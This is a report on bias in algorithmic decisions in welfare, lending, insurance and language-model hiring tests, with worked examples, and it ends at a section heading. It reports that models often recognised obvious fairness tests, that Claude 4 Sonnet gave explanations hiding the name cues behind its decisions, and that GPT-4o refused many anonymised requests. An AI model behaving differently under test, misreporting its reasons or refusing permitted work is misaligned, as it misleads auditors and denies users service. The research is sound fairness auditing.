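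Amsterdam went back to using caseworkers, whose decisions its own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch applicants. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, objected that going back was also a decision, according to the Pulitzer Center. His objection is fair with regard to bias, but the model had also failed to reduce investigations, so the city had little reason to keep it even if it had been no more biased than the caseworkers.

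### Lending: flexible models and thin files

Lenders lose money on mistakes, so they have more reason than welfare agencies to want accurate predictions, but greater accuracy can widen gaps between borrowers. Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues studied this using American mortgage data in *Predictably Unequal?*, first circulated in 2017. As *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) summarises their results, replacing a traditional model with machine learning increased differences in credit outcomes both between and within racial groups. This was mainly because the new model was more flexible in finding relationships, and its use of proxies for race mattered less.

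For example, a simple model might give everyone with an irregular income a 10 percent risk of default. A more flexible model, which can give savings more weight for these people than for others, might give a risk of 5 percent to those with savings and 15 percent to those without. If 80 percent of group A and 20 percent of group B have savings, the average predicted risk changes from 10 percent for both groups to 7 percent for A and 13 percent for B. The predictions may all be correct. Members of B with savings gain from the change, but the 80 percent without savings lose.

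A different problem arises when a lender has little information about someone. *How Costly Is Noise?* (Blattner and Nelson, 2021) studied "thin" credit files, which contain few past loans or payments. Scores based on them are noisier as well as lower. Suppose that, among both people with thin files and people with long ones, half have a 95 percent chance of repaying and half have a 75 percent chance. A model can tell the two kinds of borrower apart when their files are long, but it gives everyone with a thin file a score of 85 percent.

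| Cutoff | Accepted from a group with long files | Accepted from a group with thin files |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50% | 0% |
| 80% | 50% | 100% |

The 85 percent score shared by borrowers with thin files is correct on average, but the higher cutoff excludes every good borrower among them and the lower cutoff admits every weak one. Because they all have the same score, adjusting it cannot separate the good borrowers from the weak ones. To find the good borrowers, a lender needs more information, such as a record of rent payments.

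*Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era* (Bartlett and colleagues, 2022) compared algorithmic and traditional mortgage lenders. It used loans for which government-backed institutions take on the default risk and set charges for it by rule, so risk is unlikely to explain why two borrowers with the same charge pay different interest rates. According to *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance*, Black and Latino borrowers paid more than comparable borrowers at both types of lender, but the gap was smaller at the algorithmic ones. Automation therefore seems to have narrowed the gap without closing it. However, different borrowers may choose each type of lender, so the comparison cannot show exactly what would happen if one bank replaced its loan officers with software.

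### Lending: an audit that found the reverse

A more recent audit, *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025), found that an algorithm's errors favoured Black borrowers and men. It covered 79,251 three-year personal loans that a large American online platform made in 2019. Software made every approval and pricing decision without using race or sex. The researchers had all the inputs that the platform used to estimate risk, and each borrower's monthly repayments. Earlier audits usually lacked some of these inputs, so a difference in risk could look like discrimination.

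They used a test proposed by the economist Gary Becker. If a lender sets interest rates that correctly reflect risk, loans to different groups should be about equally profitable. Higher profits on loans to one group suggest that the lender charged its members too much for the risk they posed. Comparing default rates would be less informative, because a lender that accepts every applicant whose risk of default is below 10 percent will still see more defaults in a group with many members near that limit.

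Loans to white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers earned between 8.3 and 8.8 percent a year, compared with 7.7 percent for loans to Black borrowers. Loans to women earned 9.1 percent and loans to men 8.3 percent. On this evidence, the platform charged Black borrowers and men too little for their risk compared with other groups. Black borrowers could still have paid higher interest rates than white borrowers if the extra interest did not cover the extra losses.

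Coots and colleagues considered other explanations. A cautious lender might accept lower profits on safer groups, but Black borrowers and men were among the riskiest, and the platform had aimed for higher returns from them. These groups might also have been better at turning down bad offers, but the gaps remained when the researchers estimated profits as if every approved applicant had accepted the first offer.

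The best-supported explanation is miscalibration. A model is calibrated for a group if about 10 percent of the members it gives a 10 percent risk go on to default, and likewise at other levels of risk. The platform withheld its own scores, so the researchers trained a substitute model on the same inputs. The substitute underestimated defaults among Black borrowers and slightly overestimated them among women. Actual interest rates supported this result. Among borrowers who paid the same rate, Black borrowers defaulted more often than white borrowers, and women less often than men.

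In this case, the scores were wrong on average for some groups, probably because the permitted inputs missed something relevant. This differs from noise in thin credit files, which makes scores uninformative but leaves them right on average. Coots and colleagues suggest that borrowers with the same income may differ in whether family or friends could help them through a bad month, but the cause cannot be identified from the data.

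Giving the substitute model estimates of race and sex corrected its calibration. It would also have lowered approval rates by 3 percentage points for Black applicants, raised them by 1.5 points for women, and raised average interest rates for Black borrowers by 0.8 points. American lending law forbids such a model. Overall accuracy barely changed (AUC rose from 0.665 to 0.667), so a lender tracking only AUC would not have noticed a problem.

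The findings on mortgages and personal loans are compatible. Bartlett and colleagues measured interest rates among borrowers with the same official charge for risk, while the later study measured profits after repayment, and the lenders and products differed. The platform also supplied 125,345 applications from 2021 to 2023, including rejected ones, but its repayment records cover only loans it made. The audit therefore tested prices and cannot show whether the platform wrongly rejected people in any group. The platform could have undercharged the Black borrowers it accepted while turning away others who would have repaid.

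### Selected cases and estimated race

These cases are weak evidence of how common discrimination is. Rotterdam was the only one of dozens of cities to give Lighthouse Reports such full access. Amsterdam released its documents quickly, apparently because it had worked hard on fairness. The lending platform supplied its own data. Organisations that open their systems may be more careful than others, which would make the average system worse than these. On the other hand, journalists look for systems they suspect of doing harm, as when ProPublica investigated COMPAS, a score that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. None of these examples involves hiring, the setting of Robin and Alex's case.

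Another weakness is that many organisations have no record of race. The hospital had patients' own descriptions of their race, and American mortgage lenders must collect the same information from applicants. That requirement let Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) test four language models on real mortgage applications in *Hidden in the Reasons*. They found that disparities can appear in the reasons a model gives for a denial as well as in its approval rates. For other loans, American law generally bars lenders from asking about race, so auditors estimate it from names and addresses.

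The standard method starts with how people who share a surname describe their race in the census, then adjusts for where the person lives:

P(race | surname, area) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(area | race)

The symbol ∝ means "in proportion to". Suppose half the people with a certain surname are Black and half are white. If someone with that name lives in an area that contains 4 in every 10,000 Black Americans and 1 in every 10,000 white Americans, the estimated chance that the person is Black is 80 percent. If those two figures are reversed, the estimate is 20 percent. Two people with the same surname can therefore receive different racial labels only because they live in different areas.

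*How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026) tests how errors in inferring race affect an audit. The study matched the records of about 1.85 million North Carolina voters, who had stated their own race, with car insurance prices by postcode, age and sex. A version of the inference method that also uses first names labelled 65 percent of Black voters as Black and 32 percent as white.

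Mistakes like these mix the groups. Suppose members of group B pay $110 and members of group A pay $100. If a quarter of the people labelled B actually belong to A, and a tenth of those labelled A belong to B, the averages become $107.50 and $101. An auditor would then measure a gap of $6.50 instead of $10. Xin and colleagues prove that such errors reduce the spread between groups when the numbers of people mislabelled in each direction balance out.

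The real data gave a different result. The table shows how many more dollars per month each group paid than white drivers. In the middle column, each person's price is set to the average for their true group, which isolates the effect of mixing.

| Group | Self-reported race | Effect of mixing alone | Estimated race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 2.66 | 1.71 | 3.42 |
| Hispanic | 3.55 | 2.52 | 3.32 |
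| Asian | 2.04 | 1.68 | 1.77 |

Mixing alone would have hidden about a third of the gap for Black drivers, but the gap measured using estimated race was 29 percent too large. The measured gap was still too large after adjusting for age, sex and the area's income, poverty and unemployment, at $2.27 instead of $1.74.

This happens because the method tends to label Black people in mostly white areas as white, and white people in mostly Black areas as Black. If insurance costs more in mostly Black areas, the group it labels Black will include too many people who face those higher prices. The effect is probably unusually strong in North Carolina's data, because every price was an average for a postcode, age and sex, so errors linked to location were tied especially directly to price. The problem might be smaller for a lender that sets rates by each person's finances.

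The finding matters for the audit of the lending platform, which had to estimate race from surnames and addresses. Coots and colleagues reasoned that errors in these estimates may have made the racial gaps look smaller than they were. This would be true if the errors only mixed the groups. But if people in some areas were both easier to label as Black and more likely to default for local reasons, the true gap in profits could be smaller than the estimated gap (7.7 percent against 8.3 to 8.8 percent). The researchers got similar results when they assigned each borrower the single most likely race instead of using probabilities, but both methods use the same names and addresses. Their race-aware model is ambiguous in the same way, because an estimate of race based partly on address also gives the model information about the neighbourhood.

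Better estimates would help, and Xin and colleagues cite several attempts to improve them. They also point to a more direct solution from a British government study, in which a trusted third party holds data on people's self-reported race and runs the audit without sharing that data with the company.

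## Paired-application tests of language models

In a paired-application test, researchers write job applications that signal different identities but are otherwise the same. They therefore control which identity each application signals, whereas some audits of deployed systems had to estimate people's race from names and addresses. The audits also did not cover hiring. Social scientists had long used paired applications to test human employers, and results for language models are usually compared with those findings.

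### The human baseline

For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago newspapers with fictitious résumés, each randomly assigned a White-sounding or African-American-sounding name. Résumés with White-sounding names got 50 percent more callbacks. According to a National Bureau of Economic Research summary, *Employers' Replies to Racial Names*, applicants with White names had to send about 10 résumés to get one callback, and applicants with African-American names about 15.

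A much larger experiment, reported in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (Kline, Rose and Walters, 2022), found a smaller gap. The researchers sent more than 83,000 applications to 108 of the largest American employers, and distinctively Black names lowered the chance of a reply by 2.1 percentage points. The gap differed widely between companies, and the researchers identified 23 that discriminated against Black applicants, allowing for about 5 percent of those identifications to be wrong. Men and women got replies about equally often on average, but the gap between them varied even more from company to company than the racial gap did, evidently because some employers preferred men and others preferred women.

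### Why only differing verdicts count

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, by Gao, Jiang and Yan, applies this design to fourteen language models. The researchers took about 6,000 real entry-level vacancies and wrote four pairs of candidates for each. The two candidates in a pair were identical except that one had a distinctively White name and the other a distinctively Black name. The researchers told each model to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to a phone interview for one candidate at a time, which produced 24,024 pairs of verdicts per model.

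Most of those pairs don't affect the direction of a gap, because the model makes the same decision about both candidates. Suppose a model judges 100 pairs. It accepts both candidates in 60 pairs, rejects both in 30, accepts only the White-named candidate in 7, and accepts only the Black-named candidate in 3. The acceptance rates are 67 percent for White-named candidates and 63 percent for Black-named candidates, and the 4-point gap equals (7 − 3) / 100. The 90 matching pairs add 60 acceptances to each group, so they cancel out in the subtraction.

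If names had no effect, the other ten pairs would split like coin tosses. Ten tosses produce a split of 7 to 3 or worse about a third of the time, so this result would be weak evidence. A split of 700 to 300 would almost never happen by chance. McNemar's test turns this reasoning into a number:

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

Here b is the number of pairs in which only the White-named candidate succeeds, and c is the number in which only the Black-named candidate does. A value above 3.84 occurs by chance less than 5 percent of the time. The value was about 186 for GPT-3.5-turbo, which OpenAI released in 2023, and about 0.6 for GPT-5.4-mini, from 2026.

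| Model | Release | Share of "yes" answers | Only White name accepted | Only Black name accepted | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2023 | 91% | 953 | 443 | 2.12 for White names |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2024 | 48% | 381 | 527 | 0.61 for Black names |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2024 | 42% | 1,460 | 2,183 | 3.01 for Black names |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 2026 | 49% | 543 | 792 | 1.04 for Black names |
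| GPT-5.4-mini | 2026 | 78% | 871 | 904 | No clear gap |

GPT-3.5-turbo was the only model to favour White names. Of the thirteen later models, nine favoured Black names and four showed no clear gap. Two of the nine gaps were small enough to lose statistical significance after adjusting for the number of models tested. The results for sex were similar. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of twelve later models favoured women. The largest gap in favour of women was 5.80 points, for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku.

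Gao and colleagues say that GPT-3.5-turbo reproduced the gap found among human employers, which is right in percentage points but not in relative terms. The model's gap was 2.12 points, almost exactly the 2.1 that Kline and colleagues measured. But the model accepted 91 percent of all candidates, so a White name brought only about 2 percent more callbacks, compared with 50 percent more in the Boston and Chicago experiment.

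GPT-5.4-mini gave different verdicts in 1,775 pairs, more than GPT-3.5-turbo's 1,396, but it has no measurable racial gap because the differences went in both directions about equally often. In 7 percent of pairs, an applicant would still have gained or lost an interview because of a name or random variation in the model's answers. The researchers set randomness to its minimum, but a hosted model can still give different answers to the same prompt.

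Gao and colleagues suggest that post-training caused the reversal. They did not test this, but Bone and colleagues' comparison of base and post-trained models gives the explanation some support.

### Adding a realistic setting

Earlier studies had found that a simple instruction not to discriminate removed most gaps. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested whether this still worked with more realistic requests. They gave models real résumés from information technology, changed the names, and always included one of four instructions against bias. With little other context, the gaps were close to zero.

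The researchers then added an employer's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, three commercial models (GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash) favoured Black over White candidates by 6 to 9 points. The gap in one open model, Mistral Small 24B, rose from 2 points to 11. Across all settings, gaps reached 12 points, and every clear gap favoured Black candidates or women.

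When the commercial models had to write out their reasoning before answering, the gap under Meta's description vanished, but it came back when the request also said to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates. The gap stayed about the same size when Karvonen and Marks deleted the phrases from Meta's page about welcoming people from all backgrounds, which might have explained the gap's direction.

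The written explanations did not help detect the problem. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when only the signal of race or sex changed, but neither appeared in its explanations. An employer who reviewed the explanations one by one would have found an ordinary-sounding reason each time.

Karvonen and Marks also removed the names and added a line about membership of a university's alumni network. Models favoured candidates linked to Howard or Morehouse, both historically Black institutions, over those linked to Georgetown or Emory. This result alone does not show that race was the reason, because universities also differ in reputation and specialities. The stronger evidence comes from a change they made inside the open models.

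Using a separate set of invented scenarios, the researchers took the lists of numbers in which a model represents text and averaged them for texts about Black people and for texts about White people. The difference between the averages gives a direction, u, along which the model encodes race. They then moved every new list of numbers, v, to the midpoint, b, along that direction:

v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b) u

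The term ⟨v, u⟩ measures how far v lies along u. If texts about one group average 2 on this scale and texts about the other average 6, the adjustment moves every text to 4 and changes nothing else about it. This reduced both the gaps linked to names and those linked to universities. Since the direction u came from data without these universities, the models had probably been using the universities partly as proxies for race.

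The adjustment kept gaps below 2.5 points in all the tests. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points, depending on the model. But the method requires access to a model's internal numbers, which employers who rent a commercial model do not have.

Those employers can change the instructions or delete the names. Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, tested both with 60 résumés in the standard Japanese format. On average, five models scored candidates with female names 0.16 points higher on a ten-point scale. Telling the models in Japanese to disregard name and sex barely changed the gap, while replacing the name with a placeholder removed nearly all of it. But with the placeholder, GPT-4o refused to answer 42 percent of the requests.

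Deleting names will not always work so well. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites a study of nine open models in which the writing in résumés still revealed identity after the usual identifying details were removed.

### Names and descriptions in salary estimates

Real applications usually contain several signs of identity. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made twelve versions of each of 2,484 anonymous résumés, one for each combination of two sexes and six ethnic groups. Work history, education and skills stayed the same. The male and female versions differed in the name line, which included a title and pronouns, and in some descriptive wording. For example, one candidate appeared as Emily Walker, an "understanding" professional and "people manager", and as Ryan Allen, a "technical" professional and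 "technical lead".

Five models estimated a salary for each version, once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert with fairness training. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was higher for the male versions, by 0.98 to 2.82 percent. The role with fairness training did not reliably narrow the gap. Telling the models to base the estimate on the name alone widened the gap in most cases, although they still received the whole résumé.

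To separate the effect of the name line from that of the wording, Keita and colleagues also created mixed versions of 300 résumés, with a man's name line above the wording for women or a woman's name line above the wording for men. OpenAI had retired GPT-3.5 by then, so this part covers four models. The table shows how much the male version of each element changed the estimate, in percent.

| Role and model | Name line | Wording | Both together |
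|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiter, GPT-4o-mini | −0.41* | 1.03 | 0.62 |
| Recruiter, DeepSeek | 1.47 | 1.03 | 2.50 |
| Recruiter, Llama | 1.33 | 2.34 | 3.67 |
| Recruiter, Mistral | 1.19 | 2.48 | 3.67 |
| Senior expert, GPT-4o-mini | −0.19* | 1.49 | 1.29 |
| Senior expert, DeepSeek | 0.45* | 1.51 | 1.96 |
| Senior expert, Llama | 1.99 | 1.68 | 3.67 |
| Senior expert, Mistral | 0.47* | 2.85 | 3.32 |

\* Not clearly different from zero

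The wording mattered in all eight cases and the name line in four. Where the name line had a clear effect, it accounted for between a third and three fifths of the gap, so deleting names would have left much of it. A higher estimate for someone described as a "business leader" may not be discrimination, since the phrase could indicate relevant experience. But research on recommendation letters has found that writers describe women in warmer and less assertive terms than men. If they do so even when applicants are equally able, a model that gives higher estimates for assertive wording uses it as a proxy for sex.

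The researchers also asked for ten suitable job titles. The lists for male and female versions shared few exact titles. To measure how much answers vary anyway, Keita and colleagues sent GPT-4o-mini identical requests twice for eight other résumés. The top five titles in the repeated lists had an overlap score of 0.52, where 1 means identical, compared with 0.53 for the male and female lists. In this small check, the differences between male and female lists were no larger than ordinary variation between answers, so they may not show that the models steered men and women towards different work.

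These results come from old models. GPT-4o-mini dates from July 2024, and the technical reports cited for DeepSeek, Llama and Mistral are from 2023 and 2024. Whether current models give men higher salary estimates is an open question.

### Dialect

A cover letter can reveal its writer's background even if it omits their name and university. The best-known study of this is *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri, Jurafsky and King, 2024). It adapts a technique from linguistics in which listeners judge speakers from recordings in different dialects. The researchers gave language models tweets in African American English and in standard American English, and asked what the writer was like.

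The models, which are now several generations old, linked African American English with more negative traits, such as laziness, and with less prestigious jobs. But when asked directly about African Americans, they gave positive descriptions. Neither larger models nor training on human feedback solved the problem, and the feedback appeared to widen the gap between the models' direct answers and their associations with the dialect.

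Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, repeated the test but also had models compare texts side by side, which matters for hiring because recruiters often compare candidates directly. They used 2,019 tweets in African American English and paid workers' rewrites of them in standard English. Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small OpenAI model rated each text for twelve traits on a scale from 1 to 5, either alone or next to its counterpart.

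The researchers report the gaps as effect sizes. An effect size is the average difference between the two versions divided by the standard deviation of the differences. If the standard version scores 0.3 points higher on average and the standard deviation is 0.5, the effect size is 0.6. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

When the models rated tweets separately, all three favoured standard English on nearly every trait. Effect sizes for how articulate the text was ranged from 0.59 to 0.69. Showing the models both versions side by side widened most of the gaps, by an average of 52 percent in DeepSeek-V3. Naming the dialects in a side-by-side request widened them further in DeepSeek-V3 and the OpenAI model, which is surprising if post-training teaches models to be careful whenever a group is mentioned. Other versions of Llama also favoured standard English, but side-by-side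 comparison did not consistently widen their gaps.

Kondapally and colleagues then trained Llama 3.1 8B to give both versions of a tweet the score it had given the standard one. When the model rated texts separately, this narrowed the gap for some traits, including laziness and incoherence, but widened it for others, including intelligence. The results were just as mixed when it compared texts side by side.

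It is unclear how far any of this carries over to job applications, because few people write a cover letter the way they write a tweet. The rewritten versions may also be more formal than the originals, and formality alone could raise a rating for sophistication. The study included no job offers, even simulated ones. It is good evidence that these models judge people's writing differently by dialect, but weaker evidence about how much that would change who gets hired.

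### Rating, ranking and recognising a test

Side-by-side comparison can change the direction of a gap as well as its size. For *FairFund-Bench*, Lukk (2026) wrote 600 appeals for help with rent, medical bills or education and gave them to fourteen models under different names. When the models rated appeals one at a time from 1 to 5, Black claimants scored 0.09 points higher than White claimants, and Hispanic and Asian claimants also scored slightly higher. When the models ranked several appeals together, Asian claimants placed 0.067 places lower than White claimants, and Black claimants did about as well as White claimants. These differences are tiny, since a loss of 0.067 places is equivalent to dropping one place in every 15 rankings.

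Lukk also had the models divide $10,000 between claimants. When the appeals were identical except for the names, nearly every model split the money equally. When the claimants also had different stories, equal splits became rare and the average racial gap rose from $36 to $121. The models may have split the money equally between identical appeals because they recognised a test of bias, or simply because an equal split is the right answer. Some of the $121 may be noise, because Lukk averaged the size of each model's gap regardless of direction, so random differences could not cancel out. The story affected the split far more than the name did. Claimants whose need came from something like alcoholism got $795 more if they were already in treatment or had taken a similar step.

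Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested whether the reversal between rating and ranking also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. They made 40,726 requests to five current models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, using applications in which only the names signalled race or sex. The models rated the applications, accepted or rejected them, and ranked them in groups of four.

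The researchers planned 36 comparisons in advance. They compared Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants with White ones, and women with men, in each of three domains and three formats. Chance alone would make about two of these comparisons look significant at the usual 5 percent level, so the researchers corrected for the number of tests. None of the 36 gaps was statistically significant after the correction, and the reversal did not appear. In hiring, the models rated Black applicants 0.047 points higher than White ones, with a margin of error from 0.002 to 0.092. This gap is in the same direction as Lukk's result and about half the size, so a small advantage for Black applicants may well exist.

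The order of the list mattered at least as much as race or sex seemed to. The candidate listed first among four gained 0.11 places. In standardised units this was 0.094, compared with 0.049 for the largest gap between demographic groups. The margin of error is too wide to be sure that position matters more. An employer can remove the effect of position by shuffling the list and asking the model again.

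To measure whether the models recognized the test, Vohra and Ravikiran showed each model one of its earlier requests and asked what the request had been for. Given a list of options, the models chose "a test of fairness or demographic bias" every time when the four applications were identical except for names that signalled race. They also chose it for 70 percent of the disguised tests, in which the applications varied in quality, and for 74 percent of requests that contained no comparison between groups. The list had evidently suggested the answer. When the models had to describe the purpose in their own words, they identified 89 percent of the obvious tests and 2 percent of the disguised ones.

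The models also gave tied ranks to every set of otherwise identical applications, even when the candidates differed in a hobby or a neighbourhood instead of race, so the ties were not a special response to race. The instructions allowed ties, and identical applications deserve them. But a test that always ends in a tie cannot reveal a preference, so all of the study's evidence on ranking comes from the disguised tests.

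The method depends on the two candidates being equal, and one of the checks went wrong because they weren't. Under a reworded instruction, Black applicants seemed to score 0.32 points lower. Vohra and Ravikiran traced this to a mistake in how they had distributed the names. Under the original instruction, the applications with Black names had an average rating of 2.96, and those with White names had 3.39. When they compared the same applications under both names, the effect of the rewording was 0.01 points.

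### Why the results conflict

Lukk lists eight earlier audits of language models. Two found that models favoured women or minorities, four found the opposite and two found both. The models' age explains part of the disagreement, since at least three of the four audits that found bias against women or minorities included GPT-3.5. But one of the two that found bias in their favour tested Claude 2.0, which also dates from 2023. The reversal that Gao and colleagues describe may therefore not be due to the models' age. Their only model from 2023 came from OpenAI, and Anthropic's models may never have favoured White men in the same way.

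The same model can also favour women when selecting candidates and men when estimating salaries, so a test of interview decisions is poor evidence about pay. One of the audits on Lukk's list found that GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 70B preferred candidates with female names when choosing between people but gave women lower salaries. Two studies of DeepSeek's models show a similar contrast. One version favoured women by 2.12 points when deciding on interviews, while another gave higher salary estimates when the name line had a man's name.

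Some results appear to conflict because they depend on different cues, such as the name on a résumé or its wording. GPT-4o-mini favoured women's names in interview decisions but gave higher salary estimates to the male versions of résumés. Those versions differed in wording as well as name, and the name had no clear effect on the salary estimates. Names are also an imperfect signal of race, since they carry information about education and income.

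Disguising a test is not enough on its own to produce gaps like those Karvonen and Marks found, although a company's name and culture might make a request look more genuine. Vohra and Ravikiran's disguised tests, which the models rarely described as tests, showed no clear gaps either. Karvonen and Marks's results could instead come from other effects of the added instructions and company details, or from differences between models from 2025 and 2026.

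The number of distinct cases also matters. Vohra and Ravikiran used only twelve basic profiles in each domain, under many names, while Gao and colleagues used thousands of vacancies. A very strong or very weak candidate gets the same yes-or-no verdict under any name, so only borderline cases can reveal a gap, and twelve profiles may include few of them. Both studies tested Qwen3.5-397B, which favoured Black names by 1.04 points in the larger sample. In the smaller sample, its ratings leaned slightly the same way, but the result was inconclusive.

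### What a null result shows

Finding no gap is informative only if the test could have found one. Vohra and Ravikiran checked this by adding artificial gaps of known size to their triage rankings. Their analysis estimated a gap of 0.50 as 0.48 and a gap of 0.25 as 0.19. It could not rule out zero for gaps of 0.10 and 0.05, so it could have missed a real gap of either size in the same data.

They then asked how large a gap the data could rule out. In hiring, after they had added 3,000 more rankings, the results ruled out a penalty for Black applicants of more than 0.052 places. This is below the benchmark they had chosen, the 0.067 places that Asian claimants lost in Lukk's study. In lending and triage, the smallest gaps that the rankings could reliably detect were 0.132 and 0.232 places, so finding no gap there does not rule out a penalty of 0.067 places.

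A gap too small for a test to detect can still affect many people. For yes-or-no hiring decisions, the results were compatible with an acceptance rate up to half a percentage point lower for Black applicants than for White applicants. If a widely used product screened 100,000 Black applicants, a gap of that size could mean 500 fewer interviews. The results were also compatible with no gap or a slight advantage for Black applicants.

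Bertrand and Mullainathan, like Kline and colleagues, sent applications to real employers, so they measured real decisions. The tests of language models use the same method without an employer. Gao and colleagues gave each model a short profile and a one-word question, Karvonen and Marks usually left out the job description, and Keita and colleagues named no vacancy. A commercial hiring product has its own instructions, may combine the model's answer with other scores, applies a cutoff, and may pass the result to a recruiter. The experiments with company descriptions showed that changing just one of these elements can create or remove a gap.

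Vohra and Ravikiran therefore say that their results do not establish whether any deployed system is fair. If the company behind Robin and Alex's call centre bought a screening tool built on one of these models, it could learn from a published test what to look for. To find out how the tool treats its applicants, it would have to send matched pairs through the whole process, using its own vacancies and cutoff.

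## Retraining studies: equally accurate models that disagree about a person

A retraining study rebuilds the model and compares the results for the same applicant, unlike a paired-application test, which changes the applicant and keeps the model the same. If the applicant's result changes after retraining, the reason must lie in how the model was built.

### Ten applicants, two models

Suppose the call centre hires ten applicants regardless of their scores, to check how well its software predicts who stays a year. The centre tests two versions that differ only in their random seed. Alex is applicant 3.

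| Applicant | Group | Stayed a year | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | Yes | Invite | Invite |
| 2 | A | Yes | Invite | Invite |
| 3 (Alex) | B | Yes | Reject | Invite |
| 4 | B | Yes | Invite | Invite |
| 5 | A | Yes | Invite | Reject |
| 6 | B | No | Reject | Invite |
| 7 | A | No | Reject | Reject |
| 8 | A | No | Invite | Reject |
| 9 | B | No | Reject | Reject |
| 10 | B | No | Reject | Reject |

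Each model is right about eight people, so the employer has no reason to prefer either on accuracy. But they disagree about four people, including Alex. Researchers call this disagreement between equally accurate models predictive multiplicity. The models whose accuracy is within some margin of the best form the Rashomon set, named after a 1950 film in which witnesses give credible but incompatible accounts of the same crime.

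When two models disagree about a yes-or-no outcome, one of them must be wrong. Two models that are each wrong about 20 percent of people can therefore disagree about at most 40 percent, and they disagree about no one if they make the same mistakes. Only retraining can show how much they actually disagree within the limit set by their accuracy.

Researchers measure this disagreement for one person by training many models and calculating how often two randomly chosen ones give that person the same result. If 60 of 100 models invite Alex and 40 do not, two of them agree about 52 percent of the time, barely more than the 50 percent expected from two coin tosses. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) proposes reporting this disagreement for each person under the European Union's AI law, because a model can be accurate on average and still have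 no reliable prediction for a particular applicant.

How much equally accurate models disagree depends on what varies between training runs. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) compared random starting weights, the order of the training examples and dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training. In several cases, varying the starting weights produced the widest range of accuracy, so fewer of those models came within a fixed margin of the best. The results differed greatly between datasets.

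### Telling chance from the other causes

Proxies and skewed labels usually have a similar effect each time a model is trained on the same records. In the town with two postcodes, every model that fits the records well scores qualified Southerners lower, regardless of its random seed. If 98 of 100 retrained models reject Alex, the seed doesn't explain the rejection, and the employer should examine the labels and inputs. If about half reject Alex, the outcome depends mostly on chance.

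Agreement among models does not show that a decision is correct, though. A hundred models trained on the same records of prejudiced hiring may all reject the same good applicant. Chance can also combine with the other causes. For example, a proxy may lower Alex's score to near the cutoff, and the random seed then determines whether Alex passes.

### Medical images

In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) trained 1,500 models on five collections of medical images. For each collection and type of model, they trained 50 versions that differed only in the random starting weights of the last layer. They called an image unstable if the 50 versions disagreed on its diagnosis.

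The share of unstable images ranged from 1.2 percent for one type of model on blood cells to 50 percent for another type on breast ultrasounds. The blood-cell models were trained on about 12,000 images and were 99 percent accurate. The ultrasound models were trained on 546 images and were about 88 percent accurate, so they made more errors and could disagree on more images.

A single dissenting model out of 50 makes an image unstable, so the figure of 50 percent does not mean that half the diagnoses were random. Lockfisch and colleagues cite a finding that two independently trained models disagree about as often as each is wrong, if their combined predictions are well calibrated. By that rule, two of the ultrasound models would disagree on roughly 12 percent of images.

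The models may also not have been equally good. The accuracy of one type of ultrasound model varied by up to 16 percentage points between seeds, but the researchers counted the versions as statistically indistinguishable because there were only 156 test images. McNemar's test, which compares two models on the same images, found differences between more of them. For one type of model on abdominal scans, it distinguished the best version from all but 12 percent of the others. Some of the disagreement may therefore be between better and worse models. But a hospital would struggle to pick the better ones in advance, because accuracy on the images set aside for choosing a model was a poor guide to accuracy on the final test images.

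Larger models gave more stable results when they were also more accurate. The researchers compared a network of 5.3 million weights with one of 19.5 million. On retinal scans, accuracy rose from 87 to 91 percent and the share of stable images rose by 10 percentage points. On breast ultrasounds, accuracy rose from 85 to 89 percent and the stable share by 13 points. On the other three collections, both figures changed by less than one point, although 2 to 5 percent of images switched between stable and unstable. A hospital that upgraded its model could therefore see no change in its averages even though chance now affected the predictions for different patients.

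Another remedy is to combine several models and give an answer only when they all agree. In the ten-applicant example, the two models agree about six people and are right about all six, so a recruiter would judge only the other four. Lockfisch and colleagues tested groups of two, five and ten models. In most cases the groups contradicted each other less often than single models did, and they were right more often when they answered. However, they left some images for a doctor. The method cannot catch mistakes that all the models share, and such mistakes remained common on chest X-rays. Some of the groups that read ultrasound images were also less stable than single models.

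*Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) describes an alternative that makes a prediction for every case. It finds the kinds of cases on which two models disagree substantially and moves the models' predictions for those cases closer together.

### Prisoners' risk scores

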